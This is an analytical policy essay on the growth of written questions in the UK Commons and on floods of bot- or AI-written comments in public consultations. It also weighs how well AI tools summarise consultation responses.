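In 2025, each answer cost the government £219 on average, or £17.7 million in total, according to the House of Commons Procedure Committee. In June 2026 Alan Campbell, the Leader of the House, was using a different estimate of about £230, which was the 2012 figure of £164 adjusted for inflation, and he suspected that it was too low. The government then promised to calculate the cost properly, according to Beyond the Vote's *Letter from the Leader of the House of Commons* (2026). The average is a poor guide to what the government would save if MPs asked fewer questions, because a repeat of last month's question may take an official ten minutes,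 and the department has to keep a parliamentary team either way.

Several departments have fallen behind. In the year to November 2025, the housing ministry answered 73% of "named day" questions (where the MP chooses the date for the answer) and 76% of ordinary ones on time, against a standard of 85%. The ministry had received more than 11,000 questions in the session, up 169% on 2023–24, and mostly blamed the volume. But Beyond the Vote notes that the energy department also got more questions and answered nearly all of them on time. Campbell told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that some ministers answer 80% of questions on time while others in the same department struggle to reach 50%. Volume makes punctuality harder, but management seems to matter at least as much.

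Nobody has measured the quality of answers over time. In a reply published in Parallel Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026), Campbell wrote in April 2026 that the rise in volume "inevitably has an impact on the quality of the answers". MPs had plenty of examples of bad or late answers. Tessa Munt, a Liberal Democrat, asked which clinical criteria would decide who could use a specialised service for severe ME, a chronic illness. The department replied with the general factors that determine whether a service counts as specialised. Jo Platt, a Labour MP, waited from 14 November to 27 April for two answers about ME. Wendy Chamberlain, the Liberal Democrat chief whip, asked about fuel costs for fishing boats and got an answer about drivers.

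Ministers gave bad answers before 2024 too, and these examples can't show whether bad answers have become more common. Beyond the Vote's *Letter from Josh MacAlister OBE MP* (2026) summarises internal data from the Department for Education, where the share of draft answers that needed redrafting fell from 28% in late 2025 to 23% in early 2026. As with carding, the fall could mean either better first drafts or less demanding checkers.

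Opposition MPs think poor answers lead to more questions, and that the government has this the wrong way round. Alex Burghart, a Conservative frontbencher, told the House of Commons Procedure Committee that when nine out of ten questions get a non-answer, he assumes ministers are hiding something and asks more. His party asked for about five months how the government had spent money on refurbishing Downing Street. It then got the details through a freedom of information request, which any member of the public can make.

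Poor answers can multiply questions, but probably not enough to explain this rise. Suppose MPs ask N new questions a day and ask again each time an answer fails, which happens for a share r of all answers. The total is then

N / (1 − r)

If r was 10% before 2024, the average of 296 questions included about 266 new ones. For the same 266 to produce 604 questions, r would have to rise to 56%. The share of questions that openly follow up an earlier answer stayed between 5% and 8%. That share excludes questions that an MP rewords and sends again. Edward Morello, a Liberal Democrat, said his office does this three or four times until it finds the right wording. The share also excludes the practice Chamberlain described of splitting one long question into several short ones to get better answers. Even so, an r of 56% would mean that more than half of all answers led the MP to ask again.

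### AI's part in the rise

Campbell told the committee that AI "may be one reason why we are getting more and more questions", though he gave no evidence. The Hansard Society lists AI as one of seven possible causes but doesn't estimate how much it contributed.

The committee asked five backbenchers, most of them heavy users of written questions, whether they used AI to draft them. All five said no. Chamberlain had asked around before she gave evidence and found nobody on her front bench who used AI this way. One of her backbenchers told her that writing the prompt would take longer than writing the question.

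MPs have a reason to deny using chatbots, since few would want to tell a committee that one does their scrutiny for them. They may also not know, since staff can write the questions. Morello said that his chief of staff writes most of his. But the point about prompts is a good one, because AI can save little drafting on a single sentence, unlike on a bill or a long consultation response.

A model could save a lot more time in thinking of what to ask. Ben Obese-Jecty, the Conservative who has reportedly asked more questions than any other MP, reads new government documents and types questions into his phone himself as he goes. He did this with a strategy on animal testing before a debate. A researcher could give the same document to a chatbot and get 40 questions in a minute. Someone who did that might still truthfully say that AI didn't draft the final wording.

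The timing only loosely fits AI as an explanation. MPs and their staff had had access to ChatGPT for about two years by the end of 2024, when the number of questions was just 7% above the long-run average. But more than half of the MPs were new, and some needed time to learn what written questions were for and could have started using AI tools during that time. AI detectors are unlikely to settle whether AI was responsible, because they work poorly on one-sentence texts.

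A few MPs ask many of the questions. In the second half of 2025, ten MPs asked 22% of the total and 20 asked 35%. But the top ten's share hardly changed during the year, so they account for less than a quarter of the increase from the first half to the second. The median number of questions per MP rose by 17%, from 0.41 to 0.48 per sitting day, while the total rose by 34%. The growth was therefore probably strongest among fairly active MPs outside the top 20.

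The number of early day motions also rose. Ministers don't answer these motions, so bad answers can't explain that increase. Both increases would fit what Campbell called a "questions arms race", in which MPs compete to look active. AI may well have helped some offices take part, but there is no good evidence that it started the race or that the numbers would be much lower without it.

### In defence of asking a lot

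Heavy users of written questions argue that other ways of getting an answer have become worse. Obese-Jecty told the committee that about 95% of his applications to ask a question in the chamber fail. A reply to a letter to a minister can take weeks, whereas a named day question can get an answer in four days. Duncan-Jordan uses written questions for constituents' problems because the reply has a minister's name on it and comes faster than a reply to a letter. When he arrived in the Commons, he had heard that asking many questions would slow down the work of government, but he decided to ignore this.

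The clerks mostly agree with them. Beech thought that about 99% of questions were well drafted and in good faith, and described some of the strain as "the problems of success". The carding figures partly support him. According to the same summary of the Table Office's letters, thirty MPs who asked many questions had an average carding rate of 20%, about the same as the rate for all MPs in the first year of the session. If they had been sending in whatever came to mind, the clerks would probably have queried them more often than other MPs.

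Questions asked in good faith can still be wasteful. One MP submitted 16 questions in a day, seven of which repeated questions the MP had asked in previous weeks or months. The clerks noticed because they had just started using an AI tool that finds duplicates.

Martin Wrigley, a Liberal Democrat and one of the heaviest users of written questions, would like MPs to be able to see similar questions before submitting their own, so that ministers get 15 different questions instead of the same one 15 times. MPs currently have trouble searching old questions. The House of Commons Commission told him in UK Parliament's *Written Questions and Written Statements* (2026) that the parliamentary website has been slow, partly because of the growth in written questions. An MP who can't find an existing answer is more likely to ask again.

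Campbell acknowledged that oppositions put down as many questions as they can, partly to tire ministers out, and that Labour had done it too. Outsiders find it hard to tell whether questions are meant to tire out a minister or to get information, since both involve asking a lot of awkward questions.

Any limit on questions is sensitive because a rule that treats every MP alike would fall mainly on the government's opponents. None of the 20 MPs who asked the most questions in late 2025 was Labour. Over those six months, Labour MPs who asked at least one question averaged 34, and MPs from other parties averaged 124.

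### The committee's report and the recess cap

The Procedure Committee published its report, *Written Parliamentary Questions*, on 15 September 2026. It concluded that a small number of MPs were asking so many questions that it "could be construed as an abuse of the system", at the expense of colleagues who used questions sparingly. It was also concerned that people judge MPs by how many questions they ask, and that MPs use some questions to request research that their staff or the Commons Library could do.

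The committee welcomes the use of AI to process questions faster, both in the Table Office and in departments. It also accepts AI as a drafting aid, as long as MPs take responsibility for their questions and ministers for their replies. Its summary of the findings does not attribute the growth in the number of questions to AI.

The committee would keep the limit of 20 electronic questions per sitting day. Only eight MPs averaged more than ten a day in late 2025. Bhatti pointed out that 40 MPs using their full allowance would produce the record 800. The committee warned that it might have to consider a lower limit if more MPs used their allowance every day.

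The main change concerns recesses, when the House isn't sitting. In a recess of a week or longer, MPs can submit as many questions as they like online. The clerks don't send them to departments until just before the House returns, so officials get them all at once, and some are out of date by then. Questions submitted in a shorter recess count towards the next sitting day's limit. The House agreed to this rule in 2011, according to paragraph 35 of the report, which the Commission quotes in UK Parliament's *Written Questions* (2026).

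Before 2025, MPs never submitted more than 2,000 questions in a summer recess, according to Self. In 2026 they submitted almost 6,500, and seven MPs were responsible for more than half. The committee proposed a limit of 20 questions for a recess of up to a week, plus ten for each further week, which would have allowed each MP 70 that summer. Limiting those seven MPs alone would have cut the summer's total by about two-fifths, because they could have submitted at most 490 questions between them instead of more than 3,200.

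Some of those questions would just be submitted later. At 20 a day each, the seven could submit the rest in about 20 sitting days. Departments would still gain from a steadier flow, and some questions would no longer seem worth asking by October. Morello expects limits to push MPs towards letters and freedom of information requests, which officials also have to answer. Burghart defended unlimited questions in recess, arguing that MPs at Westminster can hand in extra questions on paper, but those at home in Essex or Scotland can't easily do so.

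The government backed the cap on 23 November 2026, and Campbell is to put a motion to the House. The House's administration said it could bring in the limits quickly after a vote. Obese-Jecty accused the government of "hiding from parliamentary scrutiny".

MPs are supposed to get better answers in return. The committee wants departments never to withhold information from an MP that they would have to release under the Freedom of Information Act. That rule would have saved Burghart's party several months. The committee also recommended a public dashboard, updated monthly, on how well each department answers. If the dashboard covers only punctuality, a department could improve its score by sending thin answers sooner. Including the share of answers that MPs had to follow up would make that harder.

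## Comment floods and the decisions that followed

The House of Commons can cap written questions because its clerks know which MP sent each one. Consultations usually accept responses from anyone, often without checking their identity, so one person with a simple program can pose as thousands of people. In most of the best-known floods of comments, officials went ahead with what they had proposed. The main exception is a clean-air rule in Southern California, though it is unclear whether officials would have gone ahead with it without the flood.

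### Net neutrality in 2017

In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates US telecoms, proposed to repeal its net neutrality rules. These rules stopped internet providers from blocking or slowing particular websites. The FCC received 21.7 million comments, according to Corcoran (2023). Only about 6% were unique, but that is still around 1.3 million.

Most of the text came from a technique much older than language models. Someone writes a template letter with several interchangeable phrases for each part, and a program picks one phrase from each list. With four options in each of ten places, one template can produce more than a million different letters. beSpacific's *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites*, which reprints a study's abstract, reports that 96% of comments showed signs of this kind of search-and-replace. Software that looks for exact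 copies can miss these letters, but a person who compares a few soon sees the pattern.

Template text doesn't make a comment fake, since real people also send letters written by a campaign. But New York's attorney general concluded in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake. A campaign funded by the broadband industry accounted for about 8.5 million of these, in favour of repeal, and one college student sent 7.7 million against it under invented names.

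The FCC adopted the repeal that December. This is weak evidence that comment floods have no influence, because fake comments were filed on both sides and most commissioners had supported repeal from the start.

### Testing machine-written messages

Language models can write comments without the repeated wording that makes template letters easy to spot. In 2019 Max Weiss tested whether anyone would notice such comments in a federal consultation on changes that Idaho wanted to make to Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes. *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* describes how he used publicly available AI to write 1,001 comments, submitted them with a program, and stopped once they made up more than half of the total. He then withdrew them.

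Nextgov's *How AI-powered bots could drive the conversation on pending federal regs* (2019) gives the total number of comments as 1,810, so everyone else had sent about 809. The website blocked one of the program's internet addresses, but submissions from the others continued. Weiss also asked 108 people who had passed a test in spotting machine-written text to classify 26 comments. They were right 49% of the time, about the same as guessing.

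The withdrawal was responsible, but it means nobody knows how officials would have treated the comments. Officials could also have checked when each comment arrived and where it came from, which can expose a flood even if every comment in it is convincing.

In an experiment, political scientists Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner sent 32,000 emails to more than 7,000 state legislators, according to The New Republic's *Here’s What Happened When ChatGPT Wrote to Elected Politicians*. Undergraduates wrote half of the emails, and GPT-3, a forerunner of the models behind ChatGPT, wrote the rest. The emails covered guns, reproductive rights, education, health care, policing and taxes.

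Kreps and Kriner assumed that a busy office would ignore a clearly robotic message and reply to one that seemed to come from a constituent. In Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement*, they report virtually identical response rates for AI-written and human-written emails on gun control and health. On education, the AI emails got more replies, but the difference could easily be due to chance. Some legislators said afterwards that they spot fakes by the lack of local detail, and a few said they represent so few people that an unfamiliar name is enough.

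A reply is poor evidence of influence, because an office may send the same letter to everyone who writes about guns. The experiment does show that staff couldn't reliably filter out AI emails by reading them, even though the model that wrote them is now very old. Current models can also add local details on request, such as a mention of the local hospital.

### What agencies respond to

Research on ordinary mass comment campaigns gives a better idea of whether volume changes decisions. *Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) compared 1,049 campaigns during 22 EPA rulemakings between 2012 and 2017 with comments from outside the campaigns. The agency referred to campaigns in its published responses, but less often than to other comments. An earlier version of the paper (2019) described the agency's response as limited and procedural, not substantive.

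The GW Regulatory Studies Center lists 411 letter campaigns sponsored by environmental groups and 198 by agriculture, energy and other industries. It put the average letter at 223 words, and a letter that short gives an agency little to work with. By contrast, Shapiro found that on rules with a large economic impact, agencies made changes on 42% of the issues that commenters raised, and on more than half of those where commenters only wanted clearer wording.

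These results are consistent with agencies caring about the content of comments and ignoring how many they receive. But they may also reflect the kinds of requests that campaigns make. Groups organise campaigns on the most contested rules, where officials are least able to make changes, and they tend to ask for large ones. A trade association that wants a clearer definition of "boiler" is asking for much less than 50,000 people who want the agency to drop the rule. To isolate the effect of volume, researchers would need to compare similar requests with and without thousands of letters supporting them.

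Judge-Lord's *Policy Influence* sorts commenters into lobbying coalitions and checks, for a random sample of rules, whether each coalition got the outcome it wanted. This method treats a group's technical comment and its supporters' letters as parts of one effort. Judge-Lord also considers an indirect route, in which a campaign wins over members of Congress, who then pressure the agency.

*Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) provides some evidence against a simple version of that route. It examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US financial markets, between 2010 and 2022. Judging by whether the final rule cited a comment, the commission was no more responsive to committee chairs and members of the majority party than to others, but it was more responsive to better comments. A powerful member may prefer to phone, which a citation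 count would miss.

Some people think agencies should take genuine campaign letters more seriously. The Center for Progressive Reform argues that borrowed wording is no reason to dismiss a comment, since companies spend heavily on professionals to draft theirs. This argument is fair and applies equally to someone who uses a chatbot to express an opinion they really hold. But letters that repeat an argument add to its weight only if decision-makers care how many people agree.

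### A clean-air rule in Southern California

Elected decision-makers have more reason to care. The South Coast Air Quality Management District regulates air quality for more than 17 million people in and around Los Angeles, and most of its board members are elected local politicians. In June 2025 the board voted 7–5 against a plan to phase out gas furnaces and water heaters, which emit nitrogen oxides that form smog. In CleanTechnica's *Advocates call on California Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* (2026), Chris Chavez of the Coalition for Clean Air said the plan would have prevented nearly 2,500 premature deaths and 10,000 new asthma cases a year.

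Before the vote, the district received more than 20,000 comments against the plan. A spokesperson called this "an unusually high number", according to Canary Media's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?*. The Los Angeles Times later traced the comments to CiviClick, a Washington company that describes itself as an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Government Technology, which reprinted the investigation, reports that district staff and public records confirmed the source. Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign.

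The number of authentic comments is less clear. District staff contacted a sample of the people named on the comments, and some replied that they had not sent one. California Environmental Voters' *Advocates call on CA Attorney General, LA District Attorney to investigate* alleges that the campaign used residents' names without their consent, but acknowledges that the extent of this and who paid for the campaign are unknown. CiviClick denies the allegation.

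A small check like this can show that a problem exists, but not how large it is. Suppose an agency contacts 200 people, 20 reply, and five of those deny writing. If the 20 are typical, a quarter of the comments are false, or 5,000 out of 20,000. If everyone who didn't reply wrote their comment, the figure is 2.5%, or 500. People who have just learned that someone used their name are probably more eager to reply than others. Some who deny writing may have clicked "send" on a website months earlier and forgotten.

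In a campaign like this, a platform might find real opponents of a rule and use AI to write a different email for each of them to approve, so the emails would express real people's opinions in AI-written words. Or it might send AI-written emails that the supposed writers have never seen. The two kinds of email can look the same to the agency.

Planning Magazine describes the emails as "ultimately swaying" the board, while the Los Angeles Times said they "may have swayed" it. The more cautious wording is right, because the plan's supporters also sent thousands of comments and its opponents were also lobbying in person. In *Tell SoCal regulators*, an appeal for comments in favour of the rules, Earthjustice complained that industry representatives had pressed for delay at public meetings on 10 January, five months before the vote, and that their efforts seemed to be working.

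Those efforts included comments, so the timing doesn't rule out an effect from the flood either. Two members changing sides would have reversed the result, so even a small effect could have been decisive. Records of what the members said about the plan before and after the emails arrived would be much better evidence than the fact that the emails came first.

### The bots in the UK vapes consultation

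In October 2023 the UK government began a consultation on smoking and youth vaping, including possible restrictions on disposable vapes. It received 118,756 responses in eight weeks. The government's *Creating a smokefree generation and tackling youth vaping consultation* (2024) reports that officials excluded 90,835 of these as the work of bots and analysed the other 27,921.

Bot Mutiny's *UK Disposable Vapes Consultation* (2026) summarises a study by the public health researchers Nason Maani and Anna Gilmore, in which all 90,835 responses flagged as bot-generated contained only multiple-choice answers, with no written text. All but two answered just three questions, and over 99.9% of those opposed restrictions on disposable vapes. Many people now describe this as an AI flood. In stories based on the study, Bowthorpe (2026) did so for doctors in *Most responses to smoking bill consultation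 ‘generated by AI bots’*, and the Guardian called it an attempt to use AI to derail health policy.

A short script that fills in a web form can do this, and people could write such scripts long before ChatGPT. Nothing in the study suggests that a chatbot wrote the script, though one may have. *Study documents attempt at large-scale bot interference in a public health consultation* (2026), from Gilmore's own University of Bath, mentions bots and automated interference but not AI. The case therefore provides no evidence about AI-drafted text.

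It is very good evidence of how badly a count can mislead. Among the genuine responses, 79.6% supported restrictions. If officials had counted everything, 81.3% would have appeared to oppose them. The sender also used far more bots than necessary. If V people respond honestly and a share s of them support a proposal, the number of fake opponents needed to produce a tie is

V × (2s − 1)

For the vapes question, that is about 16,500 responses, less than a fifth of those received. For a consultation with 200 genuine responses and 80% support, it would be only 120, which officials might never notice.

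The department found these bots because they were crude. Their answers didn't follow the online form's route for human respondents, and many were duplicates sent in quick succession from a few internet addresses. Maani and Gilmore couldn't check the classification because the department withheld the technical data. They also couldn't tell who was responsible, though they thought the pattern suggested a coordinated campaign. A department spokesperson said that the controls had "worked effectively in this case". That seems right, but a sender who used more addresses and completed the form properly would have been harder to catch.

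The ban took effect on 1 June 2025, according to Tobacco Tactics' *New TCRG Research on Industry Response to Ban on Single-Use E-cigarettes*. The government had said in its consultation response that it would legislate on disposables separately, although some reports credit the ban to the Tobacco and Vapes Act, which became law almost 11 months after the ban took effect. The bots might not have stopped the ban even if officials had missed them, because the government had already announced legislation on most of the consultation's proposals on 7 November 2023, a month before the consultation closed.

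A bot that could write would also have taken up officials' time. The form had 27 optional text boxes, each with a limit of 300 words. If every bot had filled in just one, officials would have had another 27 million words to read. At 250 words a minute, that would take one person about 1,800 hours, or roughly a working year.

### Comments to the US tax authority

The Government Accountability Office's *Tax Regulations* (2026) describes a surge of AI-written comments at the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the US tax authority. In August 2023, the IRS and its parent department, the Treasury, proposed rules on reporting cryptocurrency transactions, and the public posted 44,821 comments. Some commenters said they had used AI, and others complained that AI spam would make it harder for officials to hear them.

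This was very unusual for a tax rule. GAO picked ten proposed tax regulations at random and found that they had received between 0 and 11,050 comments each, with a median of about 13.

IRS officials told the auditors that AI had increased the number of comments and the work, because a chatbot writes a different comment for each person even when they all make the same point. If each of the 44,821 comments took two minutes, one official would need almost 1,500 hours, or nearly nine months of full-time work.

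Yet the officials said they had enough staff at the time and that the comments did not substantially change the timetable. They seldom use their software for finding near-duplicates because it takes time to set up. They gave the same account of a proposed tax credit for clean hydrogen, which drew 29,989 comments after interest groups gave their members templates. The Treasury and the IRS completed both sets of rules within about 16 months. So in the best-documented case, AI-written comments caused extra work but apparently little delay.

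This is the officials' assessment, and agencies don't like to admit that they skimmed comments. Nobody has tested whether each comment got as much attention as it would have in a smaller pile, or whether other tax rules got less attention in the meantime. In March 2025 Congress voted to void the December 2024 cryptocurrency rule, and the president signed the resolution in April. Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House by then, which is enough to explain the reversal without crediting the commenters.

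GAO recommended that the IRS adopt a policy for handling mass comments, including those written with AI. The Treasury refused, saying its guidelines reflect long experience and are deliberately flexible. GAO replied that the IRS manual has no specific guidance on mass comments. Officials have no way to identify AI-written comments, but they told the auditors that they must consider every unique comment whether or not AI wrote it.

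### Separating the harms

*Responding to Mass, Computer-Generated, and Malattributed Comments* (2022) distinguishes between comments that arrive in bulk, comments that a program writes, and comments that carry the name of someone who didn't send them. One comment can fit all three categories, but fitting one is little evidence that it fits another. The harms from comment floods are also worth separating, because each has different victims and a different remedy.

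Submitting a comment under another person's name harms that person, even if no official reads it, and may be a crime. Whether a person or a model wrote the text, an agency can investigate by contacting the people named, as the Southern California district did.

False impressions of public opinion do harm only if someone relies on the count, and they can arise without fake people. In Ireland, a vaping firm reportedly offered financial incentives to people who responded to a government consultation, and a US lobbying group publicised the consultation abroad, though officials wanted only the views of Irish residents. The Irish Times' *Vaping firm used financial incentives for consultation submissions, Government told* (2024) reports that the department had collected no identifying information and took all 15,821 responses at face value. For the 2026 US grants proposal, Regulations.gov showed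 an inflated total without any extra comments having been submitted.

A decision-maker who wants to know what the public thinks can commission a poll of a random sample, and a flood of comments can't change who gets asked. The UK government had such a poll from YouGov and the charity Action on Smoking and Health, in which 75% of adults in Great Britain supported banning cartoons, bright colours and the names of sweets from vape packaging.

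Lost reading time is the one harm that entirely honest commenters can cause. Thousands of cryptocurrency owners who each ask a chatbot to express a sincere objection take up as much of the tax authority's time as one person who fakes the lot. Checks on identity would therefore do nothing to reduce it. The known floods differ a good deal in which harms they did:

| Flood | False identity | False impression of opinion | Lost reading time |
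| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Net neutrality, 2017 | Millions of comments | Large, in both directions | Limited, because most text followed templates |
| UK vapes, 2023 | No known victims | Would have reversed the result, but officials removed the bots | Almost none |
| US cryptocurrency tax rule, 2023 | No evidence | Unclear | Yes, but little delay |
| Southern California, 2025 | Alleged and denied | Possible | Unclear |
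| US grants rule, 2026 | Not needed | Reported total about three times too high | None from the inflated part |

The harm to public decisions that people fear most from AI is a flood of generated text that changes the outcome. So far, only one case, in California, is a serious candidate. Some successful floods may have gone unnoticed, because a quietly distorted consultation looks like an ordinary one.

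Wrongly suspecting a flood can also do harm. An opinion piece in The Critic describes an EU consultation on tobacco in which critics alleged that bots were behind the opposition, and one suggested that the European Commission disregard the results. Journalists at Clearing The Air, a website that covers less harmful alternatives to smoking, had already spent weeks analysing the published responses, and they soon reported finding little repeated text and no suspicious bursts of submissions. The site is hardly neutral, and varied wording is no longer good evidence that people wrote something. But if officials had thrown out the results because of the allegation, they could have silenced thousands of real people. They could have answered the arguments in the responses without settling whether bots were involved.

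## Using AI to read the extra text

An official who only needs to know which arguments people have made can leave much of the reading to a language model, whether people or AI wrote the comments. The UK government's Consult tool sorted over 50,000 responses into themes for the Independent Water Commission in two hours for £240, according to the magazine Public Sector Executive. Experts then spent 22 hours checking the results. One person spending two minutes on each response would need almost 1,700 hours.

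AI-written comments may be easier to sort than human ones. *Argument Collapse* (2026) compared the main arguments that people and language models made in 195 New York Times debates. Within a debate, 65.3% of the human arguments were unique, but only 3.4% of the models' were. Many chatbot-written comments may therefore contain few distinct arguments.

AI systems that read public comments are mostly built to find out what many people said, but a US agency must also answer a significant comment even if only one person made it.

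### One objection among 10,000

Suppose an agency proposes a limit on a chemical in drinking water and gets 10,000 comments. One is from a laboratory technician who supports the limit but says the test the rule requires can't detect such low concentrations. If she is right, no water company could prove that it complies.

The system starts by removing duplicates. A common method, MinHash, splits each comment into short overlapping runs of words and estimates what share of these runs two comments have in common. If the technician pasted in a campaign's 300-word letter and added 25 words of her own at the end, the two texts would share about 92% of their five-word runs. Software that treats anything over 90% as a copy would group her comment with the campaign's, and officials might read only one letter from the group. Spangher and colleagues note that campaigns also increasingly paraphrase their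 letters or have a model rewrite them, which prevents MinHash from matching the copies. They describe reliable detection of such rewrites as an unsolved problem.

Next, a language model reads the remaining comments in batches and proposes themes, such as household bills or children's health. Officials edit the list, and the model assigns each comment to one or more themes. The technician's comment might go under "testing", along with 300 from people who want more frequent tests. That label is accurate but hides her point. Models can also overlook material in the middle of a long input, as *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries* (2025) discusses. The UK Department for Transport's tool shuffles the responses and has a model look for themes several times.

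Many systems also label each comment as for or against the proposal. The technician is in favour, so an official who looks for objections only in the opponents' comments will miss hers. The model then writes a summary, which may leave out a point from one comment in 10,000 to make room for points that thousands of people made. Epoch found that models have trouble picking out key findings in research.

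Finally, officials read a random sample to check the results. In an example from the Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025), reading 120 of 5,000 responses gives 95% confidence of seeing all 15 themes, if each appears in at least 5% of responses. Reading 120 of the 10,000 would give officials a 1.2% chance of seeing the technician's comment. For a 95% chance, they would need to read 9,500.

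If each of the four automated steps has an independent 80% chance of keeping a point like hers, the point has a 41% chance of surviving all four. Checking 500 random comments would raise the chance of finding it to about 44%.

The agency could do much better by having a model read every comment, including the near-duplicates, and flag any factual, legal or technical point that would require a change to the rule if it were true. Suppose the model catches 95% of the comments that make such a point and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. Officials would get about 200 comments, which they could read in 17 hours at five minutes each. No sample that officials could feasibly read without the model would come close to a 95% chance of including a given comment of this kind.

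The Department for Transport's tool already has a feature like this, which looks for "golden insights", points that few people raise but that matter for policy. The evaluation reports that the tool found 90% of them in live use, but the reviewers started with the tool's own list and read only a sample of the responses. A rare point that was absent from both the list and the sample would not count as a miss. In a separate test, people and the tool worked independently, but the test did not distinguish rare themes from common ones.

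### Consult against human coders

The Incubator for AI, the government team that built Consult, reports the largest test of the tool in *Consult Evaluation* (2025). In the test, 125 people reviewed the themes that Consult had assigned to 87,738 responses to questions about disability benefits. The team measured agreement with the F1 score, which combines the share of the reviewer's themes that Consult found with the share of Consult's themes that the reviewer accepted. If a reviewer chooses two themes and Consult chooses only one of them, those shares are 50% and 100%, and the F1 score is 0.67.

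Consult's agreement score with a single reviewer was 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. Reviewers left Consult's themes unchanged for 73% of responses, and two reviewers chose identical themes for 65%.

The reviewers saw Consult's answers first and only had to correct them, so this result doesn't show that Consult is better than people. If two reviewers each changed a different, random 20% of Consult's answers and never made the same change, each would agree with Consult 80% of the time but with each other at most 64% of the time. Consult would look more consistent than the reviewers even if many of its answers were wrong. The median review took 19 seconds, which is enough time to read a short response but not to think about it for long.

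The Department for Transport, which developed its tool with the Alan Turing Institute, ran tests both with and without this problem. The table also includes the result that Makinson, Lowe and colleagues (2025), in *Consult Evaluation*, got for a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures:

| Tool and material | Did people see its answers first? | F1 score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Consult, cosmetic procedures | Yes | 0.76 |
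| Consult, disability benefits | Yes | 0.82 |
| Department for Transport, live consultations | Yes | 0.93 |
| Department for Transport, separate test data | No | 0.75 |

The last two rows cover different questions, so seeing the answers first may explain only part of the gap. Even 0.75 is respectable, because human coders also disagree a lot. On the questions where the department could make the comparison, the tool agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other.

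Finding the themes was harder than assigning them. Without human help, the department's tool found 124 of the 165 themes that people identified. About half of the themes it proposed matched none of theirs, though some of those may have been real themes that people missed.

For the disability consultation, reviewers added 19,047 themes to responses and removed 6,498, so Consult missed themes more often than it assigned wrong ones. The team also found that the corrections hardly changed the ranking of themes, but this check excluded themes that appeared in fewer than 5% of responses. That is reasonable for a report on what most people said, but it would exclude an objection from 400 out of 10,000 people, or from a single person.

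Consult did worse at first on responses from a campaign website. It scored about 0.46 and 0.42 against two reviewers, who scored 0.48 against each other. In a later round with a single reviewer, it scored about 0.86. A jump that large suggests the result depends heavily on the list of themes and on the reviewer.

In a Department for Transport test, the model gave every label a probability close to 100%, including the wrong ones. Officials therefore couldn't use these probabilities to save time by checking only the doubtful labels.

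The department still estimates that its tool saves 50% to 70% of the cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. The tool also processes every response, whereas people sometimes analyse only a sample of a very large consultation. Officials decide how much checking to do. Experts spent 22 hours on the water responses, which at 19 seconds each would be enough time for about 4,200 of them, or 8%.

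### Whose views a summary leaves out

A model can be very good at judging whether someone supports a rule and much worse at judging why. Najera, Moon and colleagues (2026), in *When Models Disagree*, gave four models 1,260 comments on a US rule about the foods that shops accepting food stamps must stock. The models correctly identified support or opposition 91% to 96% of the time. They picked the right theme from 17 categories drawn up by experts only 41% to 70% of the time, and all four agreed on the theme of just 30% of comments.

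In one comment, a convenience store worker objected to keeping a minimum number of each product on display because perishable food would spoil. One model labelled the comment "inventory waste", and two others labelled it "small business impact". Both labels are defensible, but an official who sees only the second won't learn about the spoilage. The choice of model can affect which objections an agency notices. Najera and colleagues suggest comparing several models and having people read the comments that get different labels. This is a sensible use of limited reading time, although models can also give a comment the same label and all miss the important point.

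*Participatory provenance as representational auditing for AI-mediated public consultation* (Mahajan, 2026) examined Canada's consultation on its national AI strategy. The government had used language models, with human review, to process more than 64,600 responses. For two topics, Mahajan measured how close in meaning each person's response was to the nearest sentence of the official summary. By this measure, the summaries effectively excluded 16.9% of participants on one topic and 15.3% on the other.

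Those percentages mean little, because Mahajan counted people as excluded if they scored more than one standard deviation below the average, as about 16% of people do in any normal distribution. The differences between groups are more informative. The share excluded was 88% among 193 people who distrusted technology companies and their oversight, and zero among 503 who wrote about building public trust in AI. Not every group of critics had a high rate, though. In a group sceptical of AI in education, it was 0.7%.

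Mahajan also found that six randomly chosen responses would have represented participants better than the official six-sentence summary. That comparison is a little unfair, because members of the public probably write more like each other than like a government department. Civil servants working without AI might also have left out the same views.

A more controlled test found a much smaller bias in the same direction. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) had 18 models summarise 1,000 opinions on each of two questions. People who thought most Americans disagreed with them were less well represented in the summaries, by up to 0.08 on a 0-to-1 scale for the question about tariffs and about 0.02 for the one about AI. Randomly chosen groups differed by only 0.001 or 0.002. In tests with up to 300 opinions, the summaries stopped improving once the models had about 100. Newer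 models may do better, but an agency with 10,000 comments would be wise to have a model summarise small batches first.

When each sentence of a summary links to the comments behind it, officials can catch false statements, though not omissions. The links may also reassure the public. In *Public Perceptions of Public Participation in Local Government* (2026), 72 people in Ann Arbor and Seattle used a tool that summarised comments from council meetings and cited the originals. The share who felt that local government heard their voice rose from 28% to 46%, but their belief that speakers influence the council hardly changed.

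### What US agencies use it for

The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) uses a generative AI tool to judge whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. The Department of Transportation's AI plans describe AI agents that sort comments into categories and detect their sentiment. SEJ's summary of the Bloomberg report mentions both uses.

The CDC has chosen sentiment classification, which is the task models do best but the least useful one in law, because a rulemaking isn't a vote. The technician's comment would correctly count as support. Sentiment is a poor guide to importance, since a polite letter may contain the point that defeats the rule, while a furious one may contain nothing new. Sorting comments by category helps more, if someone reads the comments in each category.

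### Tools with narrower jobs

The House of Representatives' Comparative Print Suite does much less and is easier to trust. The software shows how a bill would change the US Code, the compilation of federal statutes. If a bill replaces a phrase in a subsection, lawyers can see the amended law with the change marked. When the software can't place a change with confidence, it returns an error. Ari Hershowitz told Politico that "there's no hallucinations," according to The Next Web.

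This works because the phrase is either in the subsection or it isn't, so the task has a right answer. An error also shows a lawyer where to look. But the software would display a tax deduction that should have been a credit as clearly as a correct provision, so it can't replace the lawyer's questions about what the member wants.

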